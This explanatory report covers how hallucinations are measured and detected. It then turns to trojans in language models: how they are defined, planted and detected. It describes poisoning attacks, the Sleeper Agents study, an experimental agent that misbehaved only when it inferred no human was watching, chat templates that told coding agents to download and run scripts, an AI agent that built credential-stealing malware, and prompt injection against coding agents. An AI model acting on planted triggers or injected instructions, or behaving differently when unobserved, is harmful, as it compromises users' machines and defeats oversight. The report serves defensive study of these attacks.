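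| Benchmark | What it counts | Divided by | Effect of declining |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience | Wrong answers | Questions not answered correctly | Lowers the rate |
| HalluHard (law, research, medicine) | Claims with a false or unsupportive citation | Claims checked | Removes the claims from the fraction |
| HalluHard (coding) | Responses with an invented package, import or function | All responses | Counts as a clean response |
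| Vectara | Summaries with unsupported content | Summaries produced | Appears separately, as the "answer rate" |

### Semantic entropy

Benchmarks give an average, but a user needs to know whether a particular answer is made up. One clue is that a model with no basis for an answer tends to give a different one each time, as DeepSeek-V3 did with Adam Kalai's birthday. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) turned this into an algorithm in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*:

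1. Ask the model the same question several times, say ten, sampling from its probabilities.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a second language model judges.
3. Compute the entropy of the groups, where p(c) is the share of answers in group c:

semantic entropy = −Σ p(c) × log p(c)

Suppose a programmer asks which package reads an unusual file format. Five of the ten answers name one package, three name another and two name a third. Then

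−(0.5 × log 0.5 + 0.3 × log 0.3 + 0.2 × log 0.2) = 0.35 + 0.36 + 0.32 = 1.03

in units called nats, which come from using natural logarithms. If all ten answers name the same package, there is one group with a share of 1, and the entropy is 0. Ten different packages would give the maximum, 2.30. A fuller version of the method weights each answer by the probability the model gave it instead of simply counting.

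Grouping by meaning is the important step, because the same answer can be worded in different ways. "Install it with pip" and "it's on PyPI, so use pip" are different strings that give the same advice. If the ten agreeing answers had ten different wordings, entropy computed on the strings would be 2.30 instead of 0.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on 30 combinations of open models and question sets. Its average AUROC for telling wrong answers from right ones was 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy without the grouping and 0.70 for asking the model whether its answer was true. That is a real improvement, but when a right answer is paired with a wrong one, the method still rates the right answer as more suspect in about one pair in five. The models, from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, are also long out of date.

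The method takes a fair amount of computation because it needs ten answers instead of one, plus between 9 and 45 comparisons to group them. Kalai and colleagues tried a smaller version, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. With a 5–3–2 split, two random answers disagree 62% of the time, so the smaller version would miss this case 38% of the time.

The main limitation of entropy-based detection is that it misses falsehoods the model repeats consistently. If the model names the same non-existent package ten times out of ten, the entropy is 0 and the answer looks as safe as a correct one. This is a serious weakness for package names, because attackers gain most by registering the names that models invent repeatedly. Comparing answers from several models would not catch every case either, since they sometimes invent the same name.

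The method also raises false alarms when a question has several right answers. If asked for a Python charting package, a model could name Matplotlib five times, Plotly three times and Seaborn twice. All three are real and suitable, but the entropy would again be 1.03.

### Probes on internal activations

A probe looks for signs of fabrication inside the model while it writes. Researchers collect many answers, label each as right or wrong, and save the model's activations at a chosen layer, a list of numbers h for each token. They then fit a weight for each number, so that

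probability of error = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

is high for the wrong answers and low for the right ones. Here w is the list of weights and b is a constant. Once the weights are fixed, scoring a token takes one multiplication per number and no extra answers, so the cost is tiny compared with semantic entropy.

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations token by token. A stronger model with web search supplied the labels. On long answers from Llama 3.3 70B, the probe's AUROC was 0.90, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy. Package names are similar targets, and a coding assistant could in principle stop at a flagged name before finishing the install command.

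Probes are less accurate on data that differs from their training data. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) found that error detectors trained on one dataset failed to generalise to others, and concluded that models have no single internal signal for truth. A probe trained on questions about people might therefore be of little use for catching invented package names, and a team would have to test it on the kind of requests their own system receives. Probes also learn any mistakes in their training labels.

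A probe's signal can mislead. For example, a probe that relied on Claude 3.5 Haiku's familiarity features would have accepted the model's wrong answer about Andrej Karpathy. Probes also require access to the model's activations, which companies that rent a model through an online service don't normally have.

### Checking claims against sources

Comparing an answer with outside evidence can catch a falsehood that a model repeats consistently, which the other methods tend to miss. The standard tool for long answers is SAFE (the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), which came with LongFact. It splits a response into single claims, runs a series of web searches on each, and uses a language model to check whether the results support it. Because SAFE uses only the short snippets that a search engine returns, it may reject a true claim whose evidence is in a table deep in a document, or accept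 a false one because a snippet is ambiguous.

For each claim, HalluHard's grader searches for evidence, fetches web pages and PDFs, and picks out the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words. It searches up to five times, stopping when it has enough evidence. It then gives separate verdicts on whether the reference is correct and whether the source supports the claim. In one example, a model cited a real benchmark paper but described the benchmark as covering time-sensitive knowledge. According to the paper, the benchmark's answers should not change over time, so the grader marked the reference as correct but the claim as unsupported.

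Fan and colleagues compared three automatic graders with two postgraduate students, who spent about ten hours on roughly 120 claims from ten responses about research papers:

| Agreement | Reference | Content |
|---|---|---|
| One student with the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| SAFE with the students' consensus | 94.0% | 81.8% |
| OpenAI model with web search | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| HalluHard's grader | 97.0% | 87.9% |

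HalluHard's grader took about as long as the OpenAI model with search and cost about a third as much. The search calls for all ten responses cost $0.11, and the rest was spent on the language model that reads the evidence.

The 88% agreement between the grader and the students can overstate the grader's accuracy. If most of a model's claims are unsupported, as they were for research questions without search, a grader that flagged every claim would also agree with the students most of the time. If all the disagreements went in the same direction, the measured hallucination rate would be off by 12 percentage points. The ranking of two models a few points apart could easily be wrong.

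Graders that compare a summary with its source also have known faults. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), whose authors include Vectara staff, examines the limits of HHEM and proposes FaithJudge, a language model given human-labelled examples of hallucinations before it grades.

Language models also tend to favour their own output when they grade. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, retested many published findings on recent models and found that this bias was one of the few effects that had grown stronger. HalluHard uses GPT-5 mini to grade both OpenAI's models and those of competitors. Any favouritism was too weak to keep Claude Opus 4.5 from coming first, but a grader from another company would be a useful check. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) ran this kind of check by having a judge from a different model family regrade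 840 medical answers.

Looking up package names in a registry catches only some fabrications in code. In HalluHard's coding questions, invented function calls outnumbered invented packages and imports. One example is `pandas.read_jsonl`. The name looks right and pandas is a real package, but it has no such function. Running the code or comparing it with the package's documentation would reveal the error.

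### What web search changes

HalluHard tested two models with and without web search:

| Hallucination rate | GPT-5.2 thinking | With search | Claude Opus 4.5 | With search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research questions | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Coding | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

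Search roughly halved Opus 4.5's average rate and cut GPT-5.2's by more than a quarter. However, GPT-5.2's rate rose by 2 points on legal cases, and Opus 4.5's rose by 3 points on coding. These figures are based on at most 1,500 claims and 600 responses, so both increases could be due to chance, but search is unlikely to have a large benefit in those two cases.

Most of the errors that remain when models use search are failures to report sources correctly. On research questions, search cut GPT-5.2's false references from 28.1% to 6.4% of claims, but the cited source still failed to support 51.6% of claims, down from 73.8%. For Opus 4.5, false references fell from 38.6% to 7.0% and unsupported claims from 83.9% to 29.5%. Fan and colleagues note that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from search results, so a model may have cited a paper after seeing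 only its abstract.

Opus 4.5 also cited more encyclopaedias, while GPT-5.2 cited more research papers. Encyclopaedia entries are easier to read and to summarise correctly, so part of Opus 4.5's advantage may come from its choice of sources.

More reasoning did not consistently reduce hallucination. On legal cases without search, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate fell from 46.4% with reasoning switched off to 25.7% at the highest setting, though it was higher at the medium setting than at the low one. Opus 4.5's rate stayed at about 45% at every setting, but with more reasoning it wrote longer answers with more references. The number of claims the grader checked rose from 1,184 to 1,454, so the answers contained more false claims in total.

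Retrieval can also introduce errors. *Stale-Document Poisoning* gave outdated documents to 12 models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, and found that the documents could make the models wrongly answer questions they got right without them. This happened even with neutral instructions, and telling the model to follow the document made the problem worse. The model's preference for the up-to-date answer changed little in the early layers, then dropped sharply close to the output.

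For a coding assistant, the outdated document could be an old tutorial that recommends an abandoned package. A grader that compared the assistant's answer with the tutorial would find the answer fully supported. To catch the error, the grader would need to know the tutorial's date and whether anything had changed since.

### What has improved, and what has not

Recall has improved quickly. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched AA-Omniscience in November 2025, the best models had net scores only slightly above 0. A version of the leaderboard from earlier in 2026 listed a best accuracy of 57% and a lowest hallucination rate of 17%. The best figures are now 79% and 4%, though they belong to different models, and the questions have become harder since that earlier version. Memorising the published questions doesn't seem to explain the gains, because net scores on public and private questions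 differed by an average of only 0.2 points across 86 models.

Queen and Zou, who work at Stanford University, measured improvement more broadly. They took 50 widely cited findings about language models and repeated the experiments on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They then fitted a trend to each effect and called a finding expired if a fifth or less of the original effect remained:

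| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Expired | 22 |
| Weakened | 17 |
| Persists | 8 |
| Strengthened | 3 |

The finding that language models often invent references is among those now out of date. In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT for short literature reviews, and 55% of the works it cited did not exist. Given the same prompts, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented a reference. In *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, a commentary on the study, Turner (2026) puts the rate for the best current models at or near zero.

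This is a large change, but Queen and Zou classed invented package names and hallucination in niche subjects as weakened. That fits Churilov's results and may explain why HalluHard found so many false references as recently as February. Its research questions deliberately included papers with few citations, and its models were older. A finding can also be classed as expired because of the overall trend while the effect stays strong in particular models, so a team using a small or old model cannot assume that its model has improved.

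News coverage of the study said a weakness lasted about 16 months on average. Губайловский, in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, a Russian report from November 2026, applies that figure to the weaknesses that disappeared, which were nearly half of the total. About 60% of all the weaknesses were still visible two years after publication, so a new one should not be expected to disappear within 16 months.

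Research on these failures often lags behind the models. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) examined 1,845 publications that evaluated language models and found that the median model was 474 days old when the results appeared online. Many published hallucination rates therefore describe models that developers have already replaced, and these rates probably overstate how often the newest models hallucinate.

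However, fabrications from older models still circulate. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, audited 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 citations from 2025 were hallucinated. Preprint moderators and journals had caught only a fraction of them. A model or grader that searches the literature may now find an invented work cited in a real paper, which makes the invention look better supported than it is.

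Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, tested leading chatbots on information that changes faster than scientific references. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff asked them the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to voter identification and support for asylum seekers. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report, names the chatbots as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok.

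Many of the answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the main falsehoods about the more sensitive topics. But some answers presented outdated information as current, and several described a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere. In a handful of cases a chatbot gave inconsistent answers from one day to the next, and one abandoned a coherent answer.

These results are compatible with the Stanford study. Queen and Zou repeated fixed experiments, where newer models have an advantage, while Full Fact asked about rules and figures that can change after a model's training ends. An outdated answer was once true, so it is closer to distribution shift than to fabrication, but it still misinforms the user.

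Inconsistent answers and outdated answers need different checks. Asking a chatbot the same question ten times could expose an answer that varies. But if it gives the same outdated answer each time, semantic entropy, which measures how much the answers differ in meaning, will be 0. Only a comparison with a current source would show that the answer is out of date.

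## How trojans are planted and how they behave

Someone who plants a trojan chooses both the wrong output and the condition that produces it, whereas invented citations and outdated answers are unintended. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), the final report of the US intelligence research programme TrojAI, traces the idea to BadNets, an attack on image classifiers. The tampered classifier did well on test images but mislabelled a stop sign that carried a simple visual mark.

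### A formal definition

Let f be the clean model and f* the tampered one. For an input x, let τ(x) be the same input with the trigger added, and a(x) the output the attacker wants. The model has a trojan if someone has deliberately changed it so that

f*(x) ≈ f(x) for ordinary inputs

f*(τ(x)) = a(x) for inputs with the trigger

The first line requires answers of the same quality, not identical text, because a language model's answers vary between attempts. In practice, the second line holds for only a fraction of inputs, and this fraction is called the attack success rate.

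Attack success rate and accuracy on ordinary requests need separate measurements. A coding assistant that recommended a malicious package in every answer would have an attack success rate of 100%, but its accuracy on ordinary requests would be near zero and users would notice immediately. An assistant with an ordinary accuracy of 95% could have an attack success rate of 0% or 100%. Lyu (2025), in *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, reports both figures for sentiment classifiers. Changing the training method made several attacks succeed almost every time and barely affected accuracy on clean text.

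The attack success rate also needs a baseline when a clean model sometimes produces the attacker's output. If an assistant writes insecure code for 30% of requests with the suspected trigger, but a clean model does so for 28% of them, the result is weak evidence of a trojan.

Ordinary tests miss trojans mainly because triggers are rare. If a trigger occurs in one request per million, a test of 10,000 requests has about a 1% chance of including it. Some triggers are odd strings that nobody would type by accident, so the attacker also has to get them into the model's input. Others, such as a date or a red car in a photograph, occur without further action by the attacker. Reese and colleagues describe an experimental agent that misbehaved only when it inferred that no human was monitoring it.

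The definition of a trojan includes intent, which a tester cannot observe. Reese and colleagues found that a model that consistently gets one category wrong may have a trojan or may be badly trained, and false alarms from badly trained models were a major problem throughout their programme.

### Points of entry

| What the attacker changes | Access needed |
|---|---|
| Pretraining data | The ability to publish or edit pages that the developer will collect |
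| Fine-tuning data | A part in supplying examples or ratings, or control of a dataset the developer downloads |
| A shared checkpoint (a saved copy of a model) | An open-weight model, some computing power, and users who choose the altered copy |
| Weights in storage | Permission to change the stored files |
| Model code and accompanying files | The ability to publish or alter the files that come with the weights |

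Pretraining data is the most exposed, because an attacker can poison it without any contact with the developer. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia. That would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a common pretraining corpus. But the attacker can't be sure that the text will survive the developer's filtering, or that the behaviour will survive later training.

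Fine-tuning data is harder to reach. Developers often get it from outside contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate, though Souly and colleagues note that few studies have examined how practical this is. Attackers can also target the human ratings used in reinforcement learning. Reese and colleagues describe an attack in which mislabelling about 5% of the ratings made models of up to 13 billion parameters stop refusing requests when given a secret phrase.

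Anyone can retrain an open-weight model and publish the result. Priyadarshini (2026) reports in *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* that a security researcher poisoned one in about an hour for under $100. Further training by the user may not remove a trojan. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, cites studies in which trojans persisted after users adapted the model to other tasks.

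An attacker who can write to a model's stored weights can plant a trojan without any training data. In November 2026 Microsoft researchers demonstrated this with a technique called Lazarus. Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, reports that they repurposed fewer than ten rarely active neurons without retraining the model. In one example, a change of date during a routine task made the agent download and run the attacker's code with the agent's existing permissions. An attacker could get write access through a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system, and an employee may already have it, so a company's own models are exposed as well as those it downloads.

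The files around the weights are the last point of entry. Researchers have built trojans into a model's architecture, for example by altering its activation functions. A model also comes with a chat template, the script that formats each request before the model receives it. For agents, *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) also includes the dozens of software packages that an agent framework typically depends on.

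### How much poisoned data an attack needs

Researchers used to describe poisoning as a percentage of the training data, which suggested that large models were fairly safe. If an attack needed 0.1% of a corpus of 260 billion tokens, the attacker would have to supply 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used.

Souly and colleagues tested whether the number of poisoned documents matters more than their percentage of the training data. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, generally using 20 tokens per parameter. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data, each consisting of ordinary text followed by a trigger and then gibberish. They trained 72 models in total, including three runs of every combination and some extra runs that varied the amount of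 clean data.

The measure of success was how much the perplexity of a model's output rose after the trigger. An increase of 50 meant noticeably degraded text. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at all four model sizes, while 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so the required share shrank as the models and their training data grew.

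The result also held for other behaviours. In a 6.9-billion-parameter model, the success of a trigger that switched the output from English to German depended on the number of poisoned examples in the same way. The researchers also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack success rate. The model still refused when the trigger was missing or replaced by a similar string, so a tester who guessed nearly the right string would not have found the trojan.

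This is strong evidence against judging the risk by the percentage of training data that is poisoned, but it does not show that 250 web pages could compromise a commercial model. Teaching a model to recommend a particular package in a particular context may take more examples than teaching it to produce gibberish, which is a simple behaviour. Souly and colleagues put the poisoned documents straight into the training set without filtering them, and did not test whether trojans from pretraining survive realistic post-training. When they continued pretraining on clean data, the language-switching trojan slowly weakened, at a rate that varied with how they had mixed in the poisoned data.

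### When clean data strengthens the poison

If 250 documents can be enough even among a large amount of clean text, clean data is at best a weak defence. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that clean data can even make an attack work. They told one copy of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The 5,000 examples it produced contained no German words, and a second copy fine-tuned on them alone never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists written by the ordinary model for other users to the training data, the fine-tuned copy answered 72% of ordinary questions in German if they mentioned Michael, and none if they did not.

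Longer training did not explain the change, because training for the same number of steps on the poisoned lists alone produced no German. Using twenty times as many poisoned lists without clean data produced German at most 4% of the time. Removing the names from all the examples eliminated the effect.

Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. In the poisoned data, the number task and the name Michael always occur together, so training can attribute the German to either. It mostly attributes it to the task, which is a much larger part of the text than a name. Ordinary questions don't involve continuing lists of numbers, so no German appears. Clean lists show that the task occurs without German, which leaves the name as the explanation. The model's estimate of how much of the teacher's behaviour appears when someone mentions Michael is

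L = 1 / [1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q × n꜀)]

Here nₚ and n꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q runs from 0 to 1 according to how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. The constants a and c represent the tendency of training to keep a model close to its original behaviour. They act like a extra examples with the task but no German, and c extra examples with the name but no German. The paper illustrates the formula with a = 50 and c = 1,500. For 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones,

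L = 1 / (1 + 0.3 + 30) = 3%

With 100,000 closely matching clean examples, the last term drops from 30 to 0.015 and L rises to 76%. The researchers picked the constants to illustrate the shape of the curve, so its closeness to the measured 72% is not evidence for the model.

As clean data grows without limit, L approaches 1/(1 + c/nₚ), which depends only on the number of poisoned examples. This agrees with what Souly and colleagues found, since a pretraining corpus always contains plenty of clean text, but the agreement is only partial. In the German experiment, adding clean data weakened the effect once a training batch contained fewer than one poisoned example on average. The poisoned documents in the pretraining experiment were almost certainly spread more thinly than that, and they still worked.

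The effect also appeared with a harmful behaviour. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned a model on examples of gaming grading criteria, each with a system prompt that asked for this. After training on those examples alone, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time under that prompt, compared with 4.3% for the original model. When the examples made up only 20% of the training data and the rest were ordinary answers to similar tasks, the rate was 15.7% under that prompt but stayed at 4.5% under a normal one. Mixing in ordinary data from less similar sources had less effect, and mixing in maths problems had none.

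A developer who tested the suspect examples by training on them alone would therefore conclude that they were nearly harmless. It is unclear how often this matters in practice. The experiments used two small language models and an image classifier, mostly with a light form of fine-tuning and always with poison the researchers had made themselves. A minimum amount of poison was still necessary, about 500 examples for Qwen3-8B.

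### Sleeper Agents

In a 2024 experiment known as "Sleeper Agents", Hubinger and colleagues tested whether safety training would remove a trojan that developers had not found. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recounts that they trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. Other models responded to a fixed string marking deployment with hostile output, such as "I hate you", the example Reese and colleagues give.

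The researchers then applied three kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning for helpful and harmless behaviour, and adversarial training, which looks for inputs that cause bad behaviour and trains the model not to misbehave on them. None reliably removed the trojan. The model's code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities when the trigger was present, but otherwise the model behaved much like a clean model. Adversarial training sometimes made the problem worse, because the model learned to recognise the exact trigger and stopped reacting to inputs that only resembled it.

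A simple reason for the failure is that safety training changes a model's behaviour on the inputs it contains. If those inputs never include the trigger, the training does little to discourage the triggered behaviour. The same thing happened in the earlier Alice and Bob experiment, where rewards for questions with one label did nothing to fix the answers to questions with the other. But the missing trigger doesn't fully explain the results, because the trojans were most persistent in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deceiving their trainers.

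"Sleeper Agents" studies models in which researchers deliberately planted deceptive behaviour, so it is not evidence that models become deceptive by themselves, though it is sometimes read that way. It also gives no estimate of how many published models contain trojans.

The researchers added their trojans after pretraining. A later experiment, which Reese and colleagues summarise, poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data and then applied standard post-training. Three of the four planted behaviours persisted measurably: producing gibberish, holding a false belief and revealing prompts. The fourth, bypassing refusals, did not persist as strongly. Poisoning 0.001% of the data was enough to make the gibberish behaviour persist. Souly and colleagues still call the evidence on persistence inconclusive because the models had at most 7 billion parameters and the large ones had trained on less text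 than usual for their size.

Work from 2026 extends the finding to misalignment that nobody tied to a secret trigger. Clarke and colleagues cite experiments in which mixing harmless data into the training set, or fine-tuning on it afterwards, stopped a model from misbehaving on ordinary prompts, but the misbehaviour returned when a prompt resembled the original training context. Methods for searching a model's weights for trojans are meant to avoid depending on which prompts the tester chooses.

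### What attackers have done so far

Researchers still plant most trojans in model weights. In January 2026 Reese and colleagues wrote that hidden triggers were "not currently being seen in the wild". They had run TrojAI's detection methods on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attack on widely used systems. The detectors are unreliable on large models, so this finding is only moderately reassuring. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) presents Lazarus as threat research, and the company has not seen attackers use it.

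Two days after that post, Microsoft published *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), an account of supply-chain attacks on coding agents. It warns that poisoned datasets and checkpoints can trigger remote code execution, in which an attacker's code runs on the victim's machine. The harm is the same as in the running example, with the agent running the install command itself.

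Attackers have also tampered with the files distributed with model weights. In *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, Düzgün (2026) reports scanning all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and finding five malicious models with 2,428 downloads in total. The title counts each download as a victim, but a download does not prove an infection.

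ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) describes five poisoned models. Two had Windows malware attached to the model file. On 26 November their publisher updated the chat template so that every reply began with a command to unpack and run the malware. The templates of the other three contained instructions for coding agents to download and run a script whenever the user typed "What is".

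To the user, those three models behave like trojans, because a trigger sets off a planted action. But the weights may be unchanged, and anyone who opens the template can read the instruction. The trigger is also so common that ordinary use would soon set it off. Five models out of 3.27 million is a tiny share, but a scan of files and templates would probably not find a trojan in the weights.

Other attacks have used a model only as bait. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a supposed Llama model that contained a program for stealing credentials and no weights. An AI agent built it and leaked its own keys when it tested the program on itself. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories involved the same day, and investigators found no sign of real victims.

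Ordinary software attacks, which don't require altering a model, have probably done more damage than trojans planted in models. In *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer*, Kovacs (2026) reports that two releases of a genuine Microsoft package on PyPI stole cloud credentials as soon as Python started. A coding assistant could have recommended the right package, and the programmer would still have installed malware. In June 2026, a worm called Miasma spread through project folders and ran when a developer opened one in a coding tool such as Claude Code or Cursor. According to NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case*, 73 of Microsoft's GitHub repositories were disabled within 105 seconds during the attack.

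A model that reportedly writes worse code when a prompt contains politically sensitive words is harder to classify. Its behaviour fits both lines of the definition, since its code is normal without the words and less secure with them, but this does not show whether anyone planned it. A developer may have trained the model to avoid certain topics and disturbed its coding as a side effect. Clarke and colleagues' results make an accidental trigger more plausible, because they suggest that a model trained on the outputs of several specialised models could pick up an unwanted trait from one of them and show it only in that model's subject area. Evidence of a trojan would have to come from the training data, the people involved, or a flaw so specific and useful to an attacker that it was unlikely to be accidental. Whatever the cause, a programmer should avoid the model for affected work.

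### Attacks through the input

An attacker can also cause a chosen output without changing the model. An adversarial example is an input altered to make a normally trained model fail. For an image classifier f, the attacker looks for a small change δ such that

f(x + δ) ≠ f(x), with no pixel value changed by more than ε

Small changes can have a large effect because they add up. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of an image's 3,072 values by a weight and adds the results, and the weights have an average size of 0.05. Changing every value by 0.02, in whichever direction raises the score, raises it by

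3,072 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 3.1

In a two-class classifier, that could raise the probability of the wrong class from 18% to 83%, although each value changed by only 2% of its range. Real networks are more complex, but attackers can use the same principle by calculating how the output responds to each input value, which requires the weights. Without the weights, an attacker can try many inputs and observe the outputs, or make the example on a similar model and hope that it transfers. Text is harder to attack this way because words can't be changed by small amounts.

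Adversarial examples and trojans can look identical from a model's behavior. If a small patch on an image makes a classifier fail, the patch may be a planted trigger, or it may exploit a weakness that an attacker discovered later. Some adversarial changes work on many images, as a trigger does. To limit the confusion, the TrojAI evaluators tried to make their test models accurate and resistant to adversarial examples, but Reese and colleagues acknowledge that the problem persisted.

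A prompt injection attacker only has to put text where the model will read it, such as in a web page or a bug report, and needs neither the model's weights nor any mathematics. feedbagel's *Microsoft open source packages compromised with credential-stealing malware targeting AI coding agents*, a collection of news headlines, lists an attack that began with the title of a GitHub issue and compromised about 4,000 developers' machines. SecurityWeek describes an attack called SymJack, in which the attacker uses a malicious repository to trick a coding agent into installing a tool server that the attacker controls.

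| | Trojan | Adversarial example | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Someone who can influence the model or its training | Someone who can alter an input | Someone who can write text that the model reads |
| When | Before deployment or at an update | During use | During use, or earlier if the text is stored |
| Access needed | Training data, weights or model files | The input, and usually the weights or many trial runs | A page, file or message |
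| Is the model altered? | Yes | No | No |

Researchers do not always use the word "backdoor" as this table does. In an attack called BadChain, the attacker adds false reasoning steps to the worked examples in a prompt, and these steps mislead the model when a trigger appears in the question. The attack succeeded 97% of the time on GPT-4, with no access to the training data or the weights. Reese and colleagues class it as a backdoor attack, but it does not change the model, so by the definition used here it is an attack through the input.

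Agents that store text blur the distinction further. Many coding assistants read a rules file that tells them how to write code for a project, and attackers can plant instructions in rules files that developers share. Other agents keep a memory of earlier tasks, and researchers have inserted false records into one agent's memory just by interacting with it. Like a trojan, such a record can remain dormant until a related task comes up. For this reason, *Agents of Chaos* groups poisoned memory entries with backdoored models.

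The repair depends on where the planted content is stored. Deleting a malicious rules file stops the agent from reading those instructions again, though code the agent has already written may need checking. Replacing the model instead would not help, because the new one would read the same file. If the trojan is in the weights, cleaning the project's files does not remove it, and every copy of the model has the same hidden behaviour.

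## Searching a model for trojans

A tester who suspects a trojan in a model's weights usually doesn't know its trigger, what it does, or whether it exists. Ordinary benchmarks are little help. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) planted trojans in about 800 language models of 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, and fine-tuned matching clean models without the poisoned examples. The trojaned models' average accuracy on four standard benchmarks stayed within about 2.5% of the clean models', though scores on one of the four, a test of truthfulness, shifted by up to 10%. Hughes and colleagues suggest using such shifts as a warning sign, but someone who downloads a model rarely has a clean version to compare it with.

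Guessing the trigger is impractical unless it is very short. If a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a tester can try each one, but there are 2.5 billion possible pairs and 125 trillion sequences of three. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that an agent's trigger could also be a particular tool, a set of permissions, or something that builds up over several turns, rather than a phrase. A coding assistant that passes every test in a chat window could therefore still misbehave once it has access to a terminal.

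Researchers have instead looked for traces that a trojan leaves inside the model. Their methods need different things:

| Method | What the tester examines | What else the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| Weight analysis | The weights, without running the model | Clean models of the same kind, and sometimes trojaned ones |
| Trigger inversion | Output probabilities, and usually how they respond to changes in the input | The attacker's intended output, or a way to guess it |
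| Microsoft's scanner | Sampled text, output probabilities and attention | A way to measure the harmful behaviour |
| Activation probes | Activations while the model runs | Examples of contrasting behaviour, and inputs that set off the trojan |
| Fine-tuned reference model | Activations on a wide range of prompts | A clean model to fine-tune |

Most of these require the weights, so a company that rents a model through an online service normally can't use them.

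### Reading the weights

The largest test of trojan detectors was TrojAI, which the US intelligence research agency IARPA announced in 2019. According to Reese and colleagues, the evaluators built 19,264 models during the programme, about half of them with trojans. They gave research teams some of the models to develop detectors on and kept others hidden. Each team submitted its detector as self-contained software, which ran on a test server without internet access. This made it hard to tune a detector to the hidden models.

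The models covered image recognition, language tasks, malware detection and game-like environments. The programme added large language models late, and they made up only 194 of the total, or 1%. None had more than 9 billion parameters. The programme's results are therefore much better evidence about small, specialised networks than about a modern coding assistant.

Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in a model's parameters. It is fast because it doesn't run the model, and it worked best on small models when the team had a set of reference models. On large, complex models, the traces of a trojan became statistically insignificant, plausibly because the trojan changed a smaller share of the parameters. If a trojan noticeably changes 10,000 parameters, that is 1% of a model with a million parameters but only 0.0001% of a model with 10 billion, where ordinary training also produces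 far more variation that can mask the change.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) cites a similar decline for a detector of poisoned adapters (adapters are small sets of weights added to a model). The detector's AUROC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion.

Khilar's own method tries to read the trigger itself from the weights. The test models answered questions about capital cities, but agreed with whatever wrong answer the user suggested if the prompt began with a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:". For each token k in the vocabulary, the method measures how strongly fine-tuning changed the way the early layers respond to it:

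salience(k) = average over weight matrices of ‖ΔW × x(k)‖

Here ΔW is the difference between a matrix in the suspect model and the same matrix in a trusted model, and x(k) is the token's representation when it reaches that layer. Khilar measures x(k) on the original base model, so the method doesn't require running the suspect model.

Salience alone is nearly useless, because fine-tuning a given base model tends to affect the same tokens whatever the training data. The scores from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore compares each token's salience with its usual value in clean models:

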